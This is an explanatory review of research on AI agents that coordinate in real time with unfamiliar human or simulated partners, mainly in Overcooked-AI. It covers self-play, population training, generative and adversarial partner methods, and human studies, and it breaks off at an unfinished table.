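# Real-time human-AI collaboration with unfamiliar partners: how agents adapt and how they fail

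## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

In real-time human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI agent work on the same task at the same time, toward the same goal. A household robot that clears the kitchen with its owner would be one example, and a program that controls the second character in a cooperative video game is another. Researchers call the agent being designed or tested the *ego agent* and whoever works with it the *partner*. An *unseen partner* is a person or program whose way of playing the ego agent did not encounter in training. This case is of most practical interest because nobody can train a household robot with every household.

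An agent can master a task and still be a poor partner in it. Game-playing agents are usually trained by *self-play*, in which a program plays with copies of itself while a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the actions that raised the score more likely. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it produces pairs that work together almost perfectly but often fail when a stranger replaces one member.

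### The kitchen

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because existing environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two cooks stand on a small grid. They fetch onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every timestep each cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on the tile in front. The cooks cannot send messages, so each can learn about the other only by watching.

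Carroll and colleagues drew five kitchens, and later researchers have mostly kept them.

| Layout | What it demands of the two cooks |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a very small shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work by position: one cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling around a single loop of free tiles without blocking each other |
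| Forced Coordination | Passing things across a counter, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Finding the less obvious plan of handing onions over the central counter instead of carrying them around a long loop |

The Cramped Room and Coordination Ring layouts mainly test movement, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out, while Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit test strategy. In Forced Coordination, the weaker cook limits how well the team can do.

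### The setting in symbols

The standard formal description is the two-player cooperative Markov game. It has a set of states (where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in each pot), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions, a reward R that both players share, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the last timestep. A *policy*, written π, is a player's rule for choosing actions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the expected team return of an agent with policy π and a partner with policy π_p as

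S(π, π_p) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, aₜᵖ) ], summed from t = 0 to H,

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the agent's action and aₜᵖ the partner's. The E stands for the average over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the two players' own choices.

Self-play training searches for the policy π that maximizes S(π, π). In a *cross-play* test, the researcher trains several agents separately, usually with the same algorithm and different random seeds, and averages S(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs of different agents. A *best response* to a partner π_p is the policy π that maximizes S(π, π_p) while π_p stays fixed.

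A designer wants a high average of S(π, π_p) over the people the agent will actually play with. Testing with people is slow and costly, so researchers often substitute a *human proxy*, a model that imitates recorded human play. They usually train the proxy by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the model learns to predict the action a person took in a given situation. These clones are only rough substitutes for people. Carroll and colleagues found that theirs sometimes repeated one useless action indefinitely, so they added a rule that forces a random action after three timesteps in the same place. Unlike people, the clones also do not learn during a game.

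### Conventions

A small example shows the problem with self-play. Two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor. They score 10 if they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but 0 if they walk in opposite directions, because they block each other. Each direction is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to divide or order a task, each of which works only if both partners follow it.

Self-play will find one of the two conventions, and S(π, π) is 10 either way. Nothing in the training objective favours one direction, so small accidents early in training determine which one the agent learns. If we randomly pair agents from many separate runs, half of which settled on clockwise, a pair matches with probability ½ and the average cross-play score is 5. If a share p of the runs had settled on clockwise, the average would be 10 × (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 6.8 when p is 0.8 and lowest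 at an even split. More training would not help, since every agent already has the maximum score on the only measure it trains on. With k equally likely conventions instead of two, the average falls to 10/k.

Real games have many layers of conventions, and the losses can be much larger than half. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints; a perfect score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with one leading self-play method, varying the random seed and the network's architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one mismatched pair, one agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other responded by playing its second card.

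In Overcooked, how much worse agents score with unfamiliar partners depends on the kitchen layout. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) compared how separately trained self-play agents scored with themselves (self-play) and with each other (cross-play) on the original layouts. The two scores were almost the same in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, the agents scored 200 to 220 with themselves, equal to ten or eleven soups, and significantly less with each other. Some pairings in Forced Coordination failed entirely. A good cross-play score in Cramped Room is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work with strangers.

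Coordination Ring is the closest match to the corridor example. Zhang and colleagues examined what a set of self-play agents did in that kitchen when holding an onion in the bottom left corner. Some preferred to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to move right, which starts an anticlockwise one. People do not all follow one convention either. In a study with 25 human players, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looked at situations where conventions call for different moves. The convention equivalent to plain self-play suited about half of them.

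### The 2019 experiment

Self-play agents have beaten human experts at several competitive games without ever meeting a human in training. Carroll and colleagues argue that cooperation is different because a partner's mistake can hurt the team, while an opponent's mistake in a two-player zero-sum game can only help the agent. They illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the human plays well, but the human errs and the team gets 1, the worst result available.

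To test this on something larger, they recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Discarding incomplete and very poor games left 12 to 17 per layout. They split these into two sets and trained a model to imitate the players in each. One model served as a training partner, and they kept the other, the human proxy, for testing.

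Two of the agent types trained without human data, one through self-play and the other in a population of three agents that trained with each other. The "human-aware" agent began in self-play and then gradually moved to playing with the training clone. This gradual shift mattered in most layouts, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves.

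Each agent then played 400-timestep games with the human proxy. The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the plain clone, a program that only imitates people. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of the drop. To measure what was achievable with such an imperfect partner, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy. The self-play agents fell well short of that agent's results, while the human-aware agent came closer.

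A planning program did well when it was given the proxy's exact policy. When it planned around the training clone and then played with the proxy, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. This was partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to keep the computation manageable. Still, the result suggests that a precise best response to a slightly wrong model of the partner can be worse than a cruder policy.

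In the test with people, 60 participants each played all five layouts with only one type of agent. The human-aware agent outscored the self-play and population agents in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Agent type had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

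These figures exclude 41 games. Some were broken, and in the others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. When those games are included, the advantage over the population agent remains, but the advantage over plain self-play narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance (p = .06). The finding with people is real but modest, and much weaker than the finding with the proxy.

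Carroll and colleagues suspect that the people made up some of the difference. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup along one route, even with a person standing in it. Participants learned to step aside, which no clone could do. Other habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for a soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it would usually accept only one direction of travel for a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent still took the shorter route when carrying a dish to a pot, but with onions it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

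In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, self-play agents coordinate well with each other in cross-play, yet at least one had a habit that people did not share. Agents trained with the same algorithm can agree on things that no human would do. Cross-play detects disagreements among such agents but can miss mistakes they all make.

Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation for the 2019 result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the learner to a wider range of situations. Perhaps that variety helped, and the clone's likeness to a human mattered little. They thought this unlikely because their population agent should then have been more robust too, yet it failed in the same way. But a population of three is a weak test, and later evidence partly contradicts them. When Gessler and colleagues augmented the states that agents met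 in training, the agents played well with each other in all the original layouts, with no human data. Some of what looks like a clash of conventions seems to happen because the stranger leads the team into a situation that never came up in training, where the agent has no sensible move.

The method of Carroll and colleagues' experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) repeated its comparison of self-play and human-aware agents with a human proxy and got the same result. But they also trained an agent with a large population of partners and no human data, and it scored higher than the human-aware agent with both proxies and people. By 2026 Zhang and colleagues had counted more than 700 papers on Overcooked and unseen partners. In their own study, 73 people played with six kinds of agent, none of them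 trained by self-play in a single kitchen or with a human clone. Researchers still use the game, the five layouts and the human proxy, and still study the same problem. Raw scores from these studies are not directly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues ran games of 400 timesteps, Strouse and colleagues tested their agents together over 540, and Zhang and colleagues gave each participant 200 with each agent.

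### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research communities study unseen partners under different names. The older and broader problem is *ad hoc teamwork*. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that can collaborate with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Their examples included rescue robots arriving at an earthquake from different countries, and a new program that must work with an old one nobody can alter. They compared the problem to pick-up football, where a good player assesses the others within minutes and takes whatever role is missing.

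They also proposed a test in which the evaluator draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the candidate agent and records the score. The evaluator does the same with a rival candidate, and repeats the comparison over many teams and tasks. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions that define the field: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates' policies, and a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, as long as these do not conflict with the common objective.

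*Zero-shot coordination*, as Hu and colleagues originally defined it in 2020, is a different problem. Suppose several companies build self-driving cars separately. They can agree on a general learning method but not on what the cars will do in each situation. The problem is to find the method they should all use. The partners have also trained to coordinate with strangers, and the agents get no time to study each other.

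In one coordination game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two separate runs will probably settle on different ones, and two players who pick among the nine at random earn 0.11 on average. Since nothing distinguishes the nine, the sensible choice for two strangers is the tenth. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the same game to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. An ad hoc agent trained as the best response to a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine, because those are the levers its teammates pull. Two agents built for zero-shot coordination both pull the tenth and earn 0.9, though either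 would earn nothing with a self-play partner.

Hu and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called *other-play*. During training, it scrambles the interchangeable parts of the game (in Hanabi, the colours of the cards) separately for each player, so a convention such as "red means play" cannot form. It raised the Hanabi agents' average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left their self-play score almost unchanged. A stronger version then played with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with other agents of its kind, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee a good score with people.

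Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play can leave several incompatible solutions tied for best, and that an optimal method must then break the tie arbitrarily, which other-play was meant to avoid. Other-play may also amount to ordinary self-play in a game without known symmetries, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, and an irregular kitchen has few symmetries.

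The meanings of the two terms have since converged. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players share exactly the same reward. In most work on Overcooked, zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unseen partner from the first encounter, with no further training. This includes human partners, even though they have not trained under an agreed algorithm.

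### What real time adds

Hanabi players take turns, so each sees the other's move before choosing, and the game doesn't change while they decide. In Overcooked, both cooks act at every timestep, so the ego agent sees only what its partner did up to the previous step and has to guess its partner's current action. Standing still to decide also counts as an action, and in a narrow corridor it blocks the way.

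When two cooks meet head-on in a passage wide enough for two, each can pick a side at random until they get past. Each attempt succeeds with probability ½, so they need two attempts on average. Treutlein and colleagues describe an early algorithm for cooperative games in which agents similarly choose at random among equally good actions until they happen to coordinate. A convention can thus form during the game, though this takes a few timesteps. The self-play agents in Coordination Ring had no such fallback and repeated the same collision.

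An agent could also follow its partner. In the ring corridor, it could watch the partner's first step and walk the same way, which uses one timestep out of 400 and avoids the mismatch. This works only if the partner commits to a direction, because two followers would stand and wait for each other. Human partners usually adapt too. Stone and colleagues note that the problem is much harder to analyse when the partner may be adapting, whereas against a fixed strategy the agent need only learn that strategy and play the best response.

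An agent can correctly predict what its partner will do and still fail because it misjudges the timing. When Carroll and colleagues paired their planning program with the human proxy, much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the plan assumed a partner who moved optimally and human play was much slower. The agent's own speed matters too. A simulator can wait until both programs have chosen their moves, but in a live game with a person, the soup keeps cooking and the person keeps walking, so any delay between observation and action (the agent's *latency*) uses up time the team needs.

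## Training with a population of simulated partners

In self-play, an agent only ever meets one partner. A natural remedy is to let it practise with many, and much of the work on unseen partners since 2021 has done this in two stages. The designer first builds a *partner population* P, a set of simulated players with different habits, and freezes it, so that its members stop learning. The ego agent then plays a long series of games, each with a partner drawn from P. A reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for the policy π that maximizes the average team return

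(1/|P|) Σ S(π, π_p), summed over all partners π_p in P,

where |P| is the number of partners.

Suppose an ego agent trains in the ring corridor from the previous section with a population of two cooks, one who always walks clockwise and one who always walks anticlockwise. An agent that always walks clockwise averages 5, while one that follows its partner's first step averages close to 10, so training now favours watching the partner. The agent isn't told which partner it has and must work this out during the game, so designers usually give it a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier timesteps.

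Freezing the partners forces the ego agent to do all the adapting. If they kept learning alongside it, all three cooks could settle on walking clockwise and score 10 without watching one another. Strouse and colleagues note that agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to play alike, which may be why the co-trained population in the 2019 experiment did little better than self-play.

### How the early methods filled the population

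Strouse and colleagues introduced this method to Overcooked in 2021 under the name Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed and saved three checkpoints of each: one before any training, one when the agent had reached half its final reward, and one at the end. Agents with different seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints add less skilled partners without extra training.

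The weaker checkpoints were essential. When the population held only fully trained partners, the ego agent's team went from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Varying the partners' network architecture made up only part of the loss. In a study with 114 participants, the agent trained with checkpoints also scored significantly higher than the one trained without them, and participants preferred it to agents trained by self-play, in a co-trained population or with a human clone. The agent trained with checkpoints used the two cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents mostly used one.

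Different random seeds can still produce near-duplicates. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore paid the partners to differ. Their method averages the policies of all n partners,

π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a|s),

and adds a bonus of −α log π̄(a|s) to a partner's reward when it takes action a in state s. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. If five partners all make the same move in some situation, π̄ is 1 and the bonus is zero. If only one of them makes that move, π̄ is 0.2 and the bonus is about 1.6α. With a human proxy, the resulting ego agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard kitchens, using five separately trained partners against ten. With people, it had the highest average score of the agents tested and did about as well as two people playing together.

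However, the bonus can reward randomness as much as differences between cooks. A population in which half the cooks always turn left and half always turn right has the same average policy as one in which every cook turns left or right with equal probability at each junction. Both populations earn the same bonus, but only the first contains two conventions. In videos of their population, Zhao and colleagues point out one cook that puts an onion down in a random spot, so some of the variety was probably noise.

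Both methods also train every partner to maximize the game's score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed that such partners can miss strategies that people use. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes much more walking. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the ego agent put onions in the same pot and spoiled it. Adding partners trained from other random seeds would probably not have helped, since they would have had the same incentive to avoid tomatoes.

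Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each partner a private reward. The designer lists events that can happen in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draws a random weight for each. A partner's private reward is the weighted sum of the events that have just occurred, so a partner with a large weight on picking up tomatoes keeps fetching them. Each partner trains with a companion rewarded for the ordinary score, and only the partner joins the population. The team then dropped partners whose event counts were too similar to others' and filled half of the population's 36 places with Maximum Entropy partners.

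Paired with a scripted cook that only puts tomatoes in pots, the ego agent scored 277.9, while agents from three earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The difference was smaller with people. Sixty volunteers, split across five kitchens, first played freely and then tried to score as high as possible. In the two simplest kitchens, all the agents scored about the same in the second stage. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, the ego agent scored 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them, which it did 1.4 times per game. After free play, in which volunteers could try any habit they liked, they ranked it the most helpful agent.

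The method depends on the designer's list of events. For example, the list would need to include an event that captures a preference for keeping away from the other cook.

### Which partners deserve the most practice

Even with a good population, drawing partners evenly can produce an agent that plays well with only some of them. Suppose the ego agent scores 200 with an easy partner and 20 with a difficult one. Improving by 10% with the easy partner raises the average as much as doubling the score with the difficult one, and it may be much easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the partners by the ego agent's current score with each and drew the low-scoring ones more often. In the extreme case, the agent would always practise with the partner it scored lowest with, and training would maximize the minimum score instead of the average. In their ablation test, the best results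 required both this rule and the entropy bonus.

The average score can also rise while some partnerships get worse. If an agent goes from 100 points with each of three partners to 150, 150 and 60, its average rises from 100 to 120. Li and colleagues found signs of this in a training run of the Maximum Entropy method. The mean reward kept rising, but after a while many strategies in the population scored higher with older strategies than with newer ones. They named the problem *cooperative incompatibility*.

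COLE, a method proposed in 2023, builds its population one agent at a time. After each round, it pairs every agent with every other and records the scores. It then gives more weight to agents that cooperate badly with the rest, and trains the next agent mainly with those agents, plus some self-play. In a 130-person study, participants tended to prefer the COLE agent to its competitors on questions about teamwork and understanding.

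Favouring partners with low scores can waste training, because a low score may come from a partner who follows an unfamiliar convention, which the ego agent should learn, or from a poor cook who would do badly with anyone. An untrained checkpoint scores low with every teammate, so a rule based on scores alone can devote much of the training to it. This confusion between difficult and incompetent partners becomes much more serious when the designer deliberately creates difficult partners.

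### Generating partners that nobody trained

A population of 30 or even 100 partners is still a finite set of players. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that replaces this set with a model that can produce unlimited new partners.

The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. The encoder reads a recorded game and compresses one player's style into a vector of 16 numbers, z. The decoder predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far. Training rewards accurate predictions and also pushes the values of z towards a standard bell curve. After training, the designer can draw a random z from the bell curve, and the decoder will play as a cook with that style. Many of these cooks have styles between those of the players in the training data. The ego agent plays every game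 with a new one.

The training games can come from simulated partners, people or both. Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games for each simulated population, but had at most a few dozen recorded human games per kitchen. After training the model on simulated play, they encoded the human games, averaged their z values, and drew new partners from a bell curve centred on that average. They also used the human games to adjust the model itself. The ego agent then practises mostly with cooks whose style is close to a person's.

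In the human study, 80 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent. They played in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second adds tomatoes to the first, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives the mean team scores, including those for CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh that builds a population by rewarding partners for scoring badly with one another.

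| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
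| GAMMA model of Maximum Entropy population, steered by human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Replacing a simulated population with a model of it raised the score in all six comparisons, although the gain over the Maximum Entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.64). With human games alone, the model raised the score in only one of the two kitchens. Steering produced the highest score in both. Liang and colleagues put its advantage over the strongest competing methods at 60% and 43%, but by the scores in their table, it was about 20% over the Maximum Entropy agent in Counter Circuit and 9% over the human-clone agent in Multi-strategy Counter, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

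The CoMeDi rows show a case where the approach fails. An onion cook and a tomato cook working together can leave the kitchen in a state they cannot recover from, and CoMeDi ended up with a population that never used tomatoes. The generative model trained on those games never used them either, and its agent scored 34.7. A generative model can produce styles that fall between those in its data, but it is unlikely to invent one that is completely missing.

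### Why an adversary learns to sabotage

Sampling partners at random from a generative model still wastes training time on partners the ego agent already handles well. In other areas of machine learning, designers solve this with an adversary, a second learner that searches for the first one's weaknesses. The simplest version in a cooperative game trains a partner to minimize the team's score while the ego agent tries to maximize it. The partner soon learns to block the corridor, which keeps the score at zero whatever the ego agent does. The ego agent learns nothing from this, and no human teammate would behave this way.

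A tempting correction is to require the partner to be good at the game. The adversary could maximize the difference between the partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the ego agent,

S(π_p, π_p) − S(π, π_p).

A partner that blocks everyone now gains nothing, because it also scores zero with its own copy. But the partner can learn to recognize its copy. For example, it might begin every game by bumping into the wall twice, then make soup with the other cook if they do the same and block the corridor if they don't. Researchers call this a *handshake*. The partner scores high with itself and zero with the ego agent, which maximizes the difference between the two scores without representing any cooking style worth learning.

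In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out that methods such as CoMeDi, which reward partners for failing with each other, create the same incentive. CoMeDi counters it by starting some practice games from a mixture of self-play and cross-play situations, which makes self-play and cross-play harder to tell apart. They think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove its cause.

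Their own method, GOAT, takes away the adversary's control over the partner's individual moves. They first train a GAMMA-style generative model on games played by a Maximum Entropy population, and then freeze it. The adversary may only choose the vector z. Every few steps of training proceed as follows:

1. The adversary picks a z, and the frozen decoder turns it into a partner.
2. The partner plays with a copy of itself and with the ego agent.
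3. The difference between the two scores, called the *regret*, rewards the adversary.
4. The ego agent learns from its game in the usual way.

The partner would need a rule such as "cook with those who know the handshake and block everyone else" to sabotage. The decoder learned to imitate cooks who were trying to score, so it had little chance to learn such a rule. The adversary cannot add one because it cannot change the decoder's weights. A penalty and hard limits also keep z within the region where the decoder produces sensible play.

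Freezing does not prevent the adversary from choosing useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues trained it only to minimize the team's score, it kept returning to one small region of z, whose partners included a cook who stood still in a corner. Using regret as the objective avoids this. Suppose the ego agent can earn 40 points by cooking alone. The motionless cook would earn 0 with a copy of itself, so its regret is 0 − 40 = −40. A skilled cook who could earn 160 with a copy of itself but only 40 with the ego agent has a regret of 160 − 40 = 120. Regret separates difficult partners from incompetent ones, which the sampling rules based on low scores could not do. During training, the adversary concentrated on one region of styles and moved to another after a few iterations, presumably once the ego agent had learned to work with those partners.

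Forty people then played with GOAT and five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the previous best method, the GAMMA model of a Maximum Entropy population. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was not significantly better than that model (p = 0.35) or the plain Maximum Entropy agent (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. They did not compare GOAT with the version of GAMMA steered by human games, so it is unclear which a designer should choose when some human data is available.

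The study was also small. Each person played six games, so each agent played only about 20 games in each kitchen. Some of the p-values are far too small for so few games (the smallest is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰). The tests probably treated parts of a game as separate data points, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

### Does a diverse population cover people?

All of these methods assume that a sufficiently varied population will include a partner that plays like the person the agent later meets. Zhao and colleagues state this formally. If at least one partner's policy is close enough to the human's, and the agent does well even with its worst partner, then its score with the human cannot fall below a certain level.

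This result is useful, but its condition is hard to meet. If the most similar simulated cook chooses a different action from the person at just 1% of timesteps, the chance that they make identical choices throughout a 400-step game is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Most of the differences will be harmless, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover all of them. The designer also cannot check the condition in advance, because the human's policy is unknown.

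A large population may still miss many of the conventions an unfamiliar partner could use. If a kitchen involves k independent choices between two conventions, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so 32 partners can cover every combination for at most five choices. Adding partners would help even less in the Distant Tomato example, because any number of partners trained for the ordinary score would be unlikely to include a tomato cook.

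Results with human partners are mixed. In 2021, Fictitious Co-Play did at least as well as the human-clone agent in every kitchen. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that the human-clone agent did better in two kitchens, including Counter Circuit, where it scored 53.5 to Fictitious Co-Play's 26.2. The later study used 8 seeds instead of 32, which may explain much of the reversal. Still, in the more complicated kitchen, a clone built from a few dozen human games was a better training partner than any of the three simulated populations. Human data seems to become more valuable as the number of possible strategies grows, which is also when designers most need assurance that the training partners cover those strategies.

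Tests with human proxies cannot settle the question. Yu and colleagues compared the standard proxies' games with those of real players and found that the proxies reproduced only a narrow part of human behaviour. An agent can therefore do well with a proxy without being tested on most human styles. People also change as they play (participants in the GAMMA study scored higher in later games), while nearly all the simulated partners follow a fixed policy.

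But the training population may not need to cover every kind of partner. An agent trained with many partners can learn general habits, such as stepping aside or using whichever pot is free, that also work with people unlike any of those partners. Human studies support this to some extent, since population-trained agents have repeatedly done better with people than self-play agents, even without human data. However, these studies report averages over participants, so they do not show how an agent will do with an unusual player.

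### The 2026 challenge: blocking states

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual ways of adding diversity often fall short. Different seeds tend to produce partners with similar conventions, and randomness produces partners with no consistent convention. They think the ego agent needs competent partners that have a definite reason to do things differently.

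A simple game illustrates the problem. Four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, so there are 4! = 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play, with ten seeds, could have encountered at most ten of the 24 assignments and scored 236. The new method, State-Blocked Coordination, scored 957.

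The method creates partners by making certain situations unpleasant for them. It picks a state s̃ that has occurred in earlier play and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the game comes near it:

R̃ = R − α / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε).

Here ‖s − s̃‖ measures how far the current state is from the blocked one, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Coordination Ring, for example, blocking states in the upper passage would give a cook an incentive to go the other way. The kitchen stays the same, and the cook is still rewarded for delivering soup.

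One neural network plays all these partners. It receives the blocked state as part of its input and learns, through self-play, to cook well while avoiding that state. The ego agent plays the ordinary game without penalties and never learns which state is blocked. It plays half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. Unlike in the two-stage recipe, the partners keep learning while the ego agent trains. But they train only with each other, so training does not reward them for adopting the ego agent's habits.

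Some states are unsuitable for blocking. For example, a cook who must avoid the plate dispenser cannot serve any soup. The method therefore estimates ΔV, the expected score lost by blocking a state, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). The parameter β rises from 0 at the start of training, when every state is equally likely to be chosen, to 1 by the end, when states essential to the task are rarely chosen.

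Kang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods and compared them in the five standard kitchens. Forty people then played 60-second games with every kind of agent in every kitchen. The table includes E3T, an earlier method that doesn't use a population. Its ego agent learns to predict its partner's next action and trains with a copy of itself that acts at random 30% of the time.

| Method | Mean cross-play score, five kitchens | Deliveries per game with people |
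|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 108 | 2.1 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 279 | 2.9 |

State-Blocked Coordination had the highest score with people in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Without the blocked partners, its mean cross-play score fell from 279 to 126. Training took about two and a half hours per kitchen, compared with six and a half for GAMMA.

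The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kang and colleagues tuned that method's settings separately for each kitchen, and some of their versions of the older methods look poorly trained. In Asymmetric Advantages, their Maximum Entropy agents scored 64 in cross-play while plain self-play agents scored 499, which suggests that the Maximum Entropy agents had barely learned to cook. Their GAMMA agent did much worse with people than their Maximum Entropy agent, although Liang and colleagues had found GAMMA to be at least as good.

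State blocking is itself a way to produce diverse partners, so the study suggests that deliberately designed variety is more useful than variety from random seeds, not that diversity falls short. As in Hanabi, cross-play scores poorly predicted performance with people. Fictitious Co-Play had the second-best cross-play score but made only 1.4 deliveries per game with human partners. E3T's cross-play score was just over half as high, yet it made 2.6 deliveries with people, close to the 2.9 of State-Blocked Coordination.

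## Training across many environments

Some of an agent's failures with strangers seem to come from unfamiliar situations rather than from practice with too few kinds of partner, which is the problem population methods are designed to address. If unfamiliar situations are a common cause, a designer might do better to vary the kitchen layout during training than to vary the partner.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

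In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues describe playing with the agents released after the 2019 experiment. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents got stuck when a person put plates on several counters. They stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, even though they could do every remaining step.

To isolate this problem, the team designed a guessing game that requires no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Button number a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and must name the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat, and an odd-numbered bulb a dog. Ten pairs learned the game by self-play but failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who trained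 with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

The equivalent experiment in Overcooked used two groups of ten agents. The first trained by ordinary self-play. The second also trained by self-play, but started each practice game from a situation that had come up between strangers. To collect these situations, the researchers periodically paired all the agents with one another and saved every tenth state. No agent trained with another, and both groups practised for the same number of timesteps. The table shows the average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents did worse with strangers.

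| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | Ordinary self-play: with strangers | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with strangers |
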